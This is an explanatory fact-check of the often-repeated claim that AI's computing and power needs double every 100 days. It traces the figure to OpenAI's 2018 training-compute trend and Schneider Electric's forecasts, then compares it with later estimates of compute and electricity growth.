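# The claim that AI's computing and power needs double every 100 days

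## What did the World Economic Forum article say, and how was it repeated?

In April 2024 the World Economic Forum published an article on its website about AI's energy use. The article put the doubling time of AI's "computational power" at roughly 100 days. Forum staff and newspapers have since repeated the figure, and it also appears in a UNESCO report. Some versions apply it to computing and others to energy, though the two have grown at very different speeds.

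The article was the work of Beena Ammanath, in *How to manage AI's energy demand*, and the Forum attached a note that the views were the author's alone. Ammanath, a board member of the Centre for Trustworthy Technology, argued that AI has to grow sustainably, and suggested ways to cut its energy use. The figures sit together in one short paragraph, in this order:

1. The "computational power required for sustaining AI's rise" is doubling roughly every 100 days.
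2. A tenfold improvement in "AI model efficiency" could raise the demand for computational power by up to 10,000 times.
3. The energy needed to run AI tasks is growing by 26% to 36% a year.
4. By 2028, as a result, AI could be using more power than Iceland used in 2021.

The 100-day sentence also appears at the top of the page, as the first of three summary points. The summary omits the energy growth rate, so anyone who reads only that part sees only the faster number.

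### Computing, power and electricity

Computational power, or compute, is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs or can perform. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. AI needs compute for training, when a model learns from large amounts of data, and for inference, when the finished model answers requests. Ammanath attributed about 20% of AI's environmental footprint to training and 80% to inference.

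A growth rate for compute therefore means little unless we know which kind of compute is growing. Training compute is the number of operations used to train one model, while installed compute is the total capacity of all AI chips in service. Training compute for the largest models could grow rapidly while installed compute grew more slowly, if developers used a rising share of their chips for a few very large training runs.

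Electrical power, as distinct from computational power, is the rate at which a machine draws electricity. It is measured in watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. Electricity consumption is power added up over time, so a facility that draws 1 GW all year consumes 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). A facility's power capacity is the most it can draw, which is higher than its average draw. Ammanath presumably meant electricity consumption when comparing AI's "power" with what Iceland used in a year.

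Compute and electricity consumption grow at the same rate only if the hardware's energy efficiency, meaning the number of operations it performs per unit of electricity, stays constant. If operations grow tenfold in a year and efficiency doubles, electricity consumption grows fivefold.

### Two growth rates in one paragraph

Ammanath gave one rate as a doubling time and the other as a yearly percentage, which hides how far apart they are. For a quantity that doubles every $d$ days,

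$$\text{yearly factor} = 2^{365/d}$$

With $d = 100$, the exponent is 3.65, and the quantity grows about 12.5-fold in a year, an increase of roughly 1,150%. The doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A quantity that grows 26% a year therefore doubles every 3 years, and one that grows 36% a year doubles every 2.3 years.

Over four years, about the time between the article and the 2028 date of its forecast, the energy rate multiplies a quantity by between 2.5 and 3.4, compared with about 25,000 for doubling every 100 days.

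No single quantity can grow at both rates. For compute to grow at the faster rate and electricity use at the slower one on the same machines, better chips would have to raise efficiency nine- or tenfold every year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI computing, estimates in *AI energy use* that efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. So if both of Ammanath's rates are right, they must describe different things, such as the compute used for the largest training runs and the electricity used by AI as a whole.

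The growth rate also affects how long the savings from the article's advice would last. Ammanath suggested capping the power that chips draw, which could reduce AI's energy consumption by 12% to 15%. Growth would cancel that saving in five to eight months if energy use grew by 26% to 36% a year, or in about three weeks if it doubled every 100 days.

Ammanath's 100-day figure is for "computational power", not energy or electricity, and the energy figure two sentences later is separate and far lower. But the paragraph appears under the heading "AI and energy demand", in an article about energy, and it uses "power" to mean computing in its first sentence and electricity in its last. Later in the article, Ammanath wrote that energy consumption in conventional computing "escalates with increased computational demand". A reader could easily conclude that the 100-day figure indirectly describes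 energy use.

The larger problem is that the sentence is unclear about what doubles. "Required for sustaining AI's rise" could mean the training compute of each new leading model, all the computing used for AI in a year, or the computing that developers want but cannot get, and each meaning would need different evidence.

The other two claims are hard to use as written. Efficiency normally means getting the same result from fewer resources, so a tenfold gain in efficiency that takes 10,000 times more compute seems backwards. (At one doubling every 100 days, a 10,000-fold increase would take a little over three and a half years.) The Iceland comparison requires a starting amount of electricity as well as a growth rate, and the paragraph doesn't give the starting amount.

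### The figure inside the Forum

In July 2024, three members of the Forum's staff, Kemene, Valkhof and Greene-Dewasmes, used the figure again in *AI and energy*. They kept the reference to computational power but moved the sentence to directly after two electricity estimates, that training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, took just under 1,300 megawatt-hours and that training its successor, GPT-4, took 50 times as much. They introduced the 100-day claim with "Overall", as though it summed up those estimates.

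The two models were released about 34 months apart, so a fifty-fold rise between them is a doubling roughly every six months, not every 100 days. Doubling every 100 days would have produced a rise of more than a thousandfold, and better hardware explains only a small part of the gap.

The Forum later updated this article. The current version mentions DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot that drew wide attention in early 2025, and includes newer projections from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics. It still includes the 100-day sentence, but doesn't say what date or period the rate applies to. This omission would weaken any growth rate, but it is serious for one this fast, because a difference of a few years changes the result by a factor of thousands.

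An undated World Economic Forum video page, *How much energy is needed to power your ChatGPT conversation?*, also includes the line. The Forum credits it to unnamed "experts" and places it after a comparison of the electricity used by a ChatGPT query and a Google search. Read strictly, the sentence is still about computational power, but the Forum published the number three times, always in a piece about energy.

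### From computing to energy

The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, ran the whole paragraph in November 2024 with small changes. In *Chart of the week*, Fadah Jassem replaced the puzzling "efficiency" with "AI model development" and changed Iceland's "power" to "electricity". More importantly, Jassem added "This means" between the compute and energy figures, which Ammanath had only set next to each other. This presented the 26% to 36% annual growth in energy for AI tasks as a consequence of compute doubling every 100 days. Compute that grows 12.5-fold a year cannot lead to energy growth of about a third unless chips improve many times faster than they do. Jassem credited the passage to the World Economic Forum but omitted the note about the author's own views.

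In July 2025, a UNESCO report fully extended the claim from compute to energy use. *Smarter, Smaller, Stronger*, a report on cutting the energy use of language models, was written by UNESCO staff and researchers at University College London and the company Holistic AI. In the revised edition, Verdadero, Drobnjak and colleagues (2025) wrote that "compute demand by AI is doubling every 100 days" and that this was "driving a proportional increase in energy use". They cited a 2023 survey article on "intelligent computing", not the Forum.

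"Proportional" is wrong in principle because it leaves out improvements in hardware, but the omission makes only a modest difference in practice. If compute really doubled every 100 days across all of AI, an efficiency gain of 40% a year would only lengthen the doubling time of electricity consumption to about 115 days. The energy claim therefore depends mainly on whether the 100-day figure describes all AI computing. If it describes something narrower, such as the training of record-size models, the energy claim is badly off.

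In the next sentence of the report, Verdadero and colleagues quoted an IEA estimate that data centres' electricity consumption had grown by about 12% a year since 2017, a rate that doubles consumption roughly every six years. This was a warning sign about the 100-day figure, although AI's share could have grown a good deal faster than the total, since data centres do much besides AI. The report does not discuss the difference between the two rates.

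The news agency AFP then shortened the claim. Its story, which appeared in Malaysia as The Star's *Study* (2025), credits UNESCO itself with calculating that "AI energy demand is doubling every 100 days". This version omits both compute and the citation, so a figure that the researchers took from someone else's survey became a finding of the UN agency. The researchers' own experiments measured how much electricity language models used per task on a single graphics card, which could not give a growth rate for the world's AI. AFP may have worked from the report's first edition, whose wording may have differed. The sentence still spread widely, and the same text appeared in Geo News' *AI needs to be smaller, reduce energy footprint* in Pakistan and in The Peninsula in Qatar.

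Taken literally, the AFP version soon implies an absurd figure. Verdadero and colleagues counted about a billion ChatGPT queries a day in mid-2025, at 0.34 watt-hours each, or roughly 124 gigawatt-hours a year (they printed 310, which does not follow from their inputs). If that doubled every 100 days, ChatGPT's queries alone would be using electricity at a rate of about 3,100 TWh a year by mid-2029. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 TWh for all the world's data centres in 2030.

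### A separate case of the same confusion

The slip from computing to energy also occurs independently of the Forum's article. On 1 May 2024 the American think tank Third Way published *How AI Uses Energy*, a memo by its AI adviser, Mike Sexton. Sexton (2024) wrote that the energy used to train AI models had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. That is a doubling about every 103 days, or growth of about 11.5-fold a year. Later in the memo, he credited OpenAI with showing in 2018 that the energy required to train the most advanced models was rising tenfold each year.

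The sources in Sexton's endnotes are about a different subject, computing power. Sexton cites an *MIT Technology Review* article whose headline begins "The Computing Power Needed to Train AI" for the 3.4-month figure, and an OpenAI post called "AI and Compute" for the tenfold figure. Sexton does state which years the figure covers and that it concerns training, both of which the Forum's versions omit. Sexton also doubted that the trend would last.

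The memo includes a case in which a larger model took less energy to train than a smaller one. Google's GLaM had 1.162 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. By Sexton's figures, GLaM took 456 megawatt-hours to train, about a third of GPT-3's 1,287. Parameters are only a rough guide to training compute, so this comparison doesn't test the doubling time. Sexton attributed the lower electricity use to better chips and data centres, and a writer who treats a compute figure as an energy figure leaves out those improvements.

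## Where did the article's figures come from?

Ammanath named no sources in the text, but each of the article's figures has a close match in an earlier publication. The 100 days probably comes from OpenAI's 2018 estimate of how much computing went into the largest training runs. The 26% to 36% a year, the comparison with Iceland and the split between training and inference all match a 2023 forecast by Schneider Electric, a French company that sells equipment for data centres. The 10,000-fold figure looks like a garbled version of an argument about what it takes to make neural networks more accurate. None of these sources measured the total computing that AI uses.

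### The 100 days

The closest earlier wording is in a November 2022 survey in *Intelligent Computing*, led by Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, China. In a passage on the challenges facing computing, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2022) wrote that "the computing power required for AI is doubling every 100 days". Ammanath wrote almost the same sentence, adding "roughly" and "sustaining AI's rise".

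The UNESCO report cited this survey. Ammanath's figure probably came from it too, directly or through another writer, but Ammanath may have found the figure somewhere else.

The survey is weak evidence in any case. Zhu and colleagues gave no citation for the sentence and didn't explain which computing they meant or when it had doubled at this rate. The sentence was still uncited when the survey appeared in the journal *Intelligent Computing* the following January (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023).

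The second half of the sentence also contradicts the first. Zhu and colleagues added a projection that AI's computing needs would grow more than a million times over the next five years. Five years is 1,826 days, which allows about 18.3 doublings at one every 100 days:

$$2^{18.26} \approx 314{,}000$$

Growing a million-fold in five years takes a doubling about every 92 days, so the two numbers probably came from different places.

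Much later in the survey, Zhu and colleagues cited OpenAI's 2018 study and wrote that the computational needs of "top models" doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. This is the same 103-day doubling that Sexton applied to energy, so the 100-day figure is probably OpenAI's number, rounded. The rounding is harmless, but the survey's introduction also omits the years and the restriction to top models.

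Zhu and colleagues seem to have taken part of their account of OpenAI's work from a 2022 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which they also cite. Their account closely follows the report but adds two mistakes. CSET's researchers wrote that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times more computing power than the 2012 model that popularised deep learning. Zhu and colleagues gave the figure as six million. They also credited OpenAI's researchers with CSET's conclusion that such growth could not last. OpenAI had warned against being confident that the trend would stop in the short term.

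The survey also says the 3.4-month doubling continued until GPT-3, in 2020. This is hard to reconcile with CSET's figure of a 600,000-fold rise over eight years, which is a doubling about every five months. Doubling every 3.4 months for eight years would multiply training compute by more than 100 million.

### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI measured the training compute of selected results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information for an estimate. The series runs from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between them. OpenAI originally gave the doubling time as 3.5 months and later changed it to 3.4. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes the original passage.

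OpenAI used two methods to estimate training compute. For most of the papers, it could count the operations directly:

$$\text{compute} = \text{operations per example} \times 3 \times \text{examples} \times \text{passes over the data}$$

The operations per example are those of the forward pass, in which the network produces an answer. Multiplying by 3 adds the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the network and takes about twice as many operations. AlexNet's forward pass took about 1.5 billion operations per image, and its training went through 1.2 million images 90 times. With the factor of 3, the total is just under 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations.

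When a paper lacked these details, OpenAI started from the hardware:

$$\text{compute} = \text{number of chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{training time} \times \text{utilisation}$$

OpenAI usually assumed that graphics chips achieve a third of their peak speed in practice, a share called utilisation. AlexNet's developers had reported training it on two graphics cards for five to six days. With these figures, the hardware method gives a total only about 7% above OpenAI's direct count.

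OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three. An error of that size has little effect on the doubling time, because a 300,000-fold rise contains about 18 doublings and a factor of three is only about one and a half. Even if OpenAI had misjudged both AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero by a factor of three, in opposite directions, the doubling time between them would still be between about 2.9 and 4.1 months.

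The choice of results matters far more, because OpenAI left some important results that had needed little compute out of the trend and listed them separately. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. OpenAI estimated that the transformer took about 16 times as much compute as AlexNet, while AlphaGo Zero, from the same year, took 300,000 times as much. The compute used in a series of unusually large training runs can rise very fast while the compute used in most AI work grows slowly.

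OpenAI chose compute per model because that number was the most likely to track how powerful the best models were, and it warned that compute per model "differs greatly from total bulk compute". It also believed that most neural-network computing still went to inference, which the series leaves out.

The largest training runs were also tiny compared with the computer industry. OpenAI believed they used hardware worth less than $10 million, when the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Developers could therefore make these runs many times larger, by buying chips or moving them from other work, without much effect on the world's total computing. OpenAI attributed the trend mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

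AlphaGo Zero was more than six years old when Ammanath wrote that computational power "is doubling", and growth had slowed by then. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

### The 26% to 36% a year

The energy figure comes from Schneider Electric. In September 2023 the company published White Paper 110, a guide to designing data centres for AI. In the press release, it projected that "AI workloads" would grow by 26% to 36% a year by 2028. The release doesn't define workloads, which could mean computing or electricity.

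*Power Consumption of AI Workloads Approaches That of Small Country* (Tom's Hardware, 2023) reports Schneider's estimate that AI would draw 4.3 GW in 2023 and between 13.5 and 20 GW in 2028. Growth from 4.3 to 13.5 GW in five years is 26% a year, and growth to 20 GW is 36% a year, so the article's percentages describe electrical power.

The figures are also a company's forecast, but Ammanath presented them as an observation, writing that the energy needed for AI tasks was "already" growing at this rate.

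Schneider sells power and cooling systems to data centres, so it benefits if customers expect demand to rise. Yet even its highest estimate is far below a doubling every 100 days. At that pace, AI's power demand would have grown from 4.3 GW to 20 GW in less than eight months, instead of five years. Schneider expected the total power demand of all data centres to grow more slowly, from 54 GW in 2023 to 90 GW in 2028, or about 11% a year.

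### Iceland and a mistaken unit

Tom's Hardware also compared AI with Iceland, in nearly the same terms as Ammanath, saying that by 2028 AI would consume more than Iceland did in 2021. Just before this, the site compared AI's 4.3 GW in 2023 with Cyprus's power consumption in 2021, which it gave as 4.7 GW.

The Cyprus figure can't be right. A country that drew 4.7 GW all year would consume about 41 TWh. Cyprus has roughly a million people, so each would use more than three times as much electricity as the average American. An annual total of 4.7 TWh is much more plausible. Whoever made the comparison apparently mistook terawatt-hours a year for gigawatts.

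The table below gives each figure in both units. It assumes that Iceland used about 19 TWh in 2021, which is close to its usual annual total, and that the Cyprus figure should have been in terawatt-hours.

| | Average power | Electricity in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus, 2021 | 0.5 GW | 4.7 TWh |
| Iceland, 2021 | 2.2 GW | 19 TWh |
| AI, 2023 (Schneider's estimate) | 4.3 GW | 38 TWh |
| AI, 2028 (Schneider's forecast) | 13.5–20 GW | 118–175 TWh |

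On these figures, AI used about eight times as much electricity as Cyprus in 2023, rather than slightly less. It also used about twice as much as Iceland, so it had already passed the level that Ammanath gave for 2028 when the article came out. Schneider's forecast for 2028 is six to nine times Iceland's consumption.

The same mistake would explain why the article mentions Iceland. If someone reads Iceland's 19 TWh as 19 GW, the figure falls just below the top of Schneider's range for 2028, and Iceland looks like a natural comparison.

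Converting AI's 4.3 GW to 38 TWh a year assumes a constant draw. Schneider noted that training clusters often run at nearly full capacity, but demand for inference varies through the day. If 4.3 GW is a peak, AI consumed less than 38 TWh in 2023. But it would still have consumed more electricity than Iceland unless its average draw was only about half of the peak or lower.

### Training and inference

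The 20/80 split also matches Schneider's estimates. Tom's Hardware reported that Schneider put training at 20% of AI's power use in 2023 and inference at 80%, and expected a 15/85 split by 2028. Ammanath applied the 2023 split to AI's "environmental footprint", which is broader than power use because it also includes effects such as water use and pollution from making chips.

The split between training and inference is doubtful. The World Economic Forum's *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025) reports that training outweighed inference by about two to one in 2023, almost the reverse of Schneider's estimate. Its ratio is for workloads, which may not correspond exactly to power, but the two estimates are too far apart to put much confidence in either.

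If Schneider was right, OpenAI's trend has very little to do with AI's overall electricity use. Schneider's estimates of AI's total power use and training's share of it imply that training drew about 0.9 GW in 2023 and would draw between 2 and 3 GW in 2028, growing by 19% to 28% a year. Training was the slower-growing part of the forecast that Ammanath apparently used for energy, but the 100-day figure probably came from a trend in training alone.

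### The 10,000-fold increase

The last figure seems to come from Neil Thompson, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his co-authors. In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021), they wrote that a tenfold improvement in a model's performance would require at least 10,000 times more computation. Ammanath's sentence has the same two numbers, but the improvement is in "efficiency" and the increase is "up to" 10,000 times.

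Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) had set out the reasoning a year earlier, in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. It goes like this:

1. In general, a model's typical error falls no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Cutting the error by a factor of $k$ therefore takes at least $k^2$ times as many examples.
2. The models in question have more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow along with the number of examples, also by $k^2$.
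3. The cost of training is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of examples.

Together these give

$$\text{compute} \propto k^2 \times k^2 = k^4$$

and for $k = 10$ the result is 10,000.

Performance here means the inverse of the error, as Thompson and colleagues explained in a revised version of the paper, so a model with ten times the performance has a tenth of the error. Ammanath's puzzling sentence becomes reasonable if "efficiency" is replaced with "performance", except that "up to" turns a minimum into a maximum.

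Actual compute use was much higher than this minimum. In the 2020 version, Thompson and colleagues compared models on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and estimated that compute had grown with the ninth power of performance. At that rate, halving the error takes about 500 times as much compute, compared with a theoretical minimum of 16 times. A tenfold improvement would take a billion times as much. With more papers in the sample, they raised the exponent to 12.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.6 to 14.1.

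It isn't clear how far any of this applies to chatbots. The fourth power depends on models having more parameters than training examples, and the revised study leaves out generative language models because Thompson and colleagues wanted tests with exact right and wrong answers. Better algorithms can also replace some computing. In the 2020 version, the researchers estimated that three years of algorithmic progress was roughly equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power.

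The exponent describes how much computing an improvement requires, but not how soon anyone will use that much, so it neither supports nor contradicts a doubling every 100 days.

Thompson and colleagues also found that NASNet-A, an image-recognition network from 2018, had half AlexNet's error rate and used more than 1,000 times as much computing. They attributed only a sixfold increase to better hardware, and the rest to using more processors or running them for longer, both of which take more electricity. Energy use therefore probably did rise steeply along with compute for record-setting models in those years, although it did not for AI as a whole.

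## Has computing for AI doubled every 100 days?

The computing used to train a selection of prominent AI models doubled about every 100 days between 2012 and 2017. Since 2020, training compute for the leading language models has doubled about every five months. The total capacity of the world's AI chips has doubled about every seven months since 2022.

### OpenAI's trend after 2018

OpenAI's series ended with models from 2017. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer models to the chart. The size of the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Continuing OpenAI's trend would have required a run roughly 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

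In *AI and Compute*, the CSET report that Zhu and colleagues drew on, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated what the trend would cost if it continued. They measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. When GPT-3 came out in 2020, the trend line was at 20,000 petaflop/s-days, but training GPT-3 had taken about 3,600. The report nevertheless states that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, and Zhu and colleagues probably took the same claim from it.

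Lohn and Musser found that if computing prices stayed constant, by June 2026 a single training run on the trend line would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027. Chips would run out even sooner, since by the end of 2025 training one model would require every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

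The June 2026 date has passed. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent about $490 million training Grok 4, one of the largest known training runs.

But the near-standstill that Lyzhov found didn't last either. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3 had 34 months earlier, which is a doubling every five to six months.

### Why the estimates differ

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) was the most thorough early check. It covered 123 "milestone" models, compared with 15 in OpenAI's trend. Models qualified if they were highly cited, historically important, much better than earlier ones, or in notable use. Their training compute doubled every 5.7 months between 2012 and 2022.

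They then repeated the calculation for the period OpenAI had studied, from AlexNet in September 2012 to the end of 2017, and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 6.2. So OpenAI's figure was about right for those years. For the years after 2017, Sevilla and colleagues got 4.5 months.

Growth over the whole decade comes out slower than growth in either part because the two fitted lines don't meet. The first line ends at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations in late 2017, and the second starts at about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup>, some 20 times lower. A few very large models at the end of OpenAI's period pulled the first line up.

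Two of the most extreme were AlphaGo Zero and a related Google DeepMind system, AlphaGo Master. Most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data, so Epoch AI leaves them out when it estimates growth at the frontier (the ten largest models at any time). Frontier training compute has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018 without the two systems, or 3.3-fold with them. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards, which helps explain why OpenAI found a 3.4-month doubling and Lyzhov found almost no growth.

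Sevilla and colleagues interpreted their data in two ways. There may have been one trend that slowed after 2017, or a separate group of very large, expensive models may have emerged in late 2015, which OpenAI combined with ordinary models. They preferred the second interpretation, but were not confident that the large models were a separate group.

In more recent work, the growth rate still depends on the choice of models and starting date. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis gives growth of 4.1-fold a year for all notable models from 2010 to May 2024 and 5.3-fold for frontier models. Its recommended summary is 4- to 5-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the latest figure, 5-fold a year for frontier language models since 2020, which means doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's range for this rate is 4- to 6-fold, and even at 6-fold, computing takes about 140 days to double.

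Developers now publish less about their models, so many recent estimates are indirect. The final training run is also becoming a less complete measure of the computing needed to develop a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, although the company's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

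### Extending the trend to 2025

A worked example makes the difference between these rates easier to see. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gives AlexNet's training compute as 0.0058 petaflop/s-days and AlphaGo Zero's as 300,000 times more. That makes about 1,740 petaflop/s-days, or 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, for AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. From then until February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, is 88 months. Doubling every 3.4 months over that time gives

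$$1.5 \times 10^{23} \times 2^{88/3.4} \approx 9 \times 10^{30} \text{ FLOP}$$

Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about 20,000 times less than doubling every 100 days would predict. A calculation in the comments on Lyzhov's post implies that AlphaGo Zero took about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and starting from that figure would widen the gap.

xAI could not have trained a model on that scale. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, put the peak speed of xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, at 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. At that speed, 9 × 10<sup>30</sup> operations would take almost 1,500 years.

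Starting from AlphaGo Zero is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the model was far above the trend line. Working backwards from Lohn and Musser's figure for 2020 puts the line at about 36 petaflop/s-days in October 2017, and AlphaGo Zero used nearly 50 times as much. Extending the line itself to February 2025 gives about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, still roughly 400 times Epoch's estimate for Grok-3.

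The actual increase from AlphaGo Zero to Grok-3 was about 3,000-fold, a doubling every seven and a half months. This is slower than Epoch's 5.2 months because AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for 2017.

### All AI chips in service

AI's electricity use depends more on its total computing than on the largest training runs. The closest measure of that total is installed compute, which Epoch AI estimates from chip sales, converting each type of chip into an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. By this estimate, installed compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Over three years, that is a 36-fold increase, whereas doubling every 100 days would produce a nearly 2,000-fold increase.

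The estimate may overstate growth, because the sales records begin in 2022 and the starting total may be missing older chips. Epoch also counts what the chips could do at peak speed, not the operations they actually perform. Developers can get more work out of the same chips by keeping them busier, but going from a third of peak speed to full speed would add only about one and a half doublings, so this can't sustain a faster trend for long.

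Sales of new computing capacity grew fastest in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In the last quarter of 2022, the Nvidia and Google chips in Epoch's records came to about 91,000 H100-equivalents. A year later the figure was about 534,000, most of it from H100s themselves. That is nearly sixfold growth, or a doubling about every 140 days, so even in 2023 new capacity grew much more slowly than the 100-day rate.

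Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in installed compute will gradually slow from 3.3-fold a year towards 2.5-fold.

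A company's computing capacity can grow faster than the world total if the company takes a larger share of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the computing capacity available to OpenAI rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, doubling roughly every six months. This pace can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI points out that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, their growth will depend much more directly on how fast manufacturers make new ones.

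### The largest machines

The biggest AI supercomputers have grown more slowly than the biggest training runs. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 systems and found that the performance of the leading ones rose 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling every nine months. More chips and faster chips each accounted for about half of this growth, a factor of 1.6 a year. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but about half for the systems behind the largest training runs.

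Training compute grew faster than the machines' capacity partly because developers also trained their models for longer. More recently, that capacity has grown faster as well. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

The table compares these rates with the claim. For reference, it also includes Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

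| Quantity | Period | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100-day claim | Not stated | 12.5 | 3.3 months |
| Training compute, OpenAI's selected models | 2012–2017 | 11.5 | 3.4 months |
| Training compute, milestone models | 2012–2017 | 9.5 | 3.7 months |
| Training compute, milestone models | 2012–2022 | 4.3 | 5.7 months |
| Training compute, frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 months |
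| Installed compute | Since 2022 | 3.3 | 7 months |
| New capacity sold each quarter | 2023 | 6 | 4.6 months |
| New capacity sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Moore's law | Long-term | 1.4 | 24 months |

### The best case for the claim

The claim is right that AI computing has grown very fast. OpenAI calculated that doubling every two years, the rate of Moore's law, would have produced a 7-fold increase over the period in which training compute rose 300,000-fold. Even the slowest AI growth rates in the table are far faster than Moore's law.

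A more recent measurement, unrelated to AlphaGo Zero, is also close to 100 days. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that training compute for notable language models had grown 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, doubling every 112 days. The top of the 90% confidence interval, 12.2-fold a year, is almost exactly a doubling every 100 days. When Ammanath's article appeared in April 2024, someone who took "AI" to mean language models and looked back over seven years could have defended the 100-day figure.

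Doubling every 100 days would still have been a poor description of what was happening at the time. Language models started out small and caught up with the largest AI systems around mid-2020. Epoch attributes much of their fast growth to this catching up, and estimates that the largest language models grew about 5-fold a year afterwards.

### Could demand have grown faster than supply?

If Ammanath's "required" meant the computing that developers wanted, it could have grown faster than installed compute, which measures only what manufacturers supplied. Lohn and Musser reported in 2022 that excess demand had pushed the prices of graphics chips to two or three times their retail level, although some of that demand came from gamers and cryptocurrency miners.

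A shortage at one moment, however, doesn't show how fast demand is growing. If demand had doubled every 100 days while supply grew 3.3-fold a year, the ratio of demand to supply would have risen almost fourfold every year, and about 55-fold in three years. A shortage on that scale should have made computing much more expensive. Instead, chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

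This evidence isn't conclusive, because a chip maker can keep prices steady and make customers wait instead. Better tests would be the rental price of a given chip over time, the length of waiting lists, and the value of unfilled orders. The number of tokens (pieces of text) that models process would also help, but only with an estimate of the compute per token, which varies widely between models.

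OpenAI's spending plans give a rough idea of how much computing one very large customer wants. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If each dollar also buys 49% more computing, the amount it buys would grow about 4.5-fold in a year. OpenAI might want more than it can afford or obtain, but demand depends on price, and computing that nobody will pay for is hard to count as a need.

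### The same claim about the internet

In the late 1990s, telecoms executives and the US Department of Commerce said internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In 1998, Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman of AT&T Labs checked the claim against the available traffic data. They found that traffic had doubled every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, but about once a year otherwise.

Like OpenAI's trend, the figure had been roughly right for a short period, and people kept repeating it after growth slowed. Telecoms companies built networks for far more traffic than arrived. In 2002, after the boom collapsed, only 2.7% of fibre-optic lines were in use.

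## How fast is AI's electricity use growing?

AI's electricity use has grown quickly, but much more slowly than its computing. The IEA estimates that data centres focused on AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, a rate that doubles their use in about 20 months. The power needed for the largest training runs has doubled about once a year. If AI's total electricity use had doubled every 100 days since 2023, it would now be more than twice the whole world's actual use.

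### Why power grows more slowly than computing

A computer's power draw equals the number of operations it performs each second divided by the number it performs per joule of electricity (a joule is one watt for one second). The same division works for yearly growth factors:

$$\text{growth in power} = \frac{\text{growth in operations per second}}{\text{growth in energy efficiency}}$$

Pilz and colleagues tracked the performance, performance per watt, and power use of the leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Performance rose 2.5-fold a year and performance per watt 1.34-fold, so power should have risen by 2.5 / 1.34, or about 1.9-fold a year. Their fit to the power data gave 2.0-fold, which is close enough for trends fitted separately. At these rates, power doubled every twelve or thirteen months.

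Almost all of the efficiency gain came from better chips. But performance per chip rose 1.6-fold a year, faster than efficiency, so the power needed per chip rose by roughly 20% a year.

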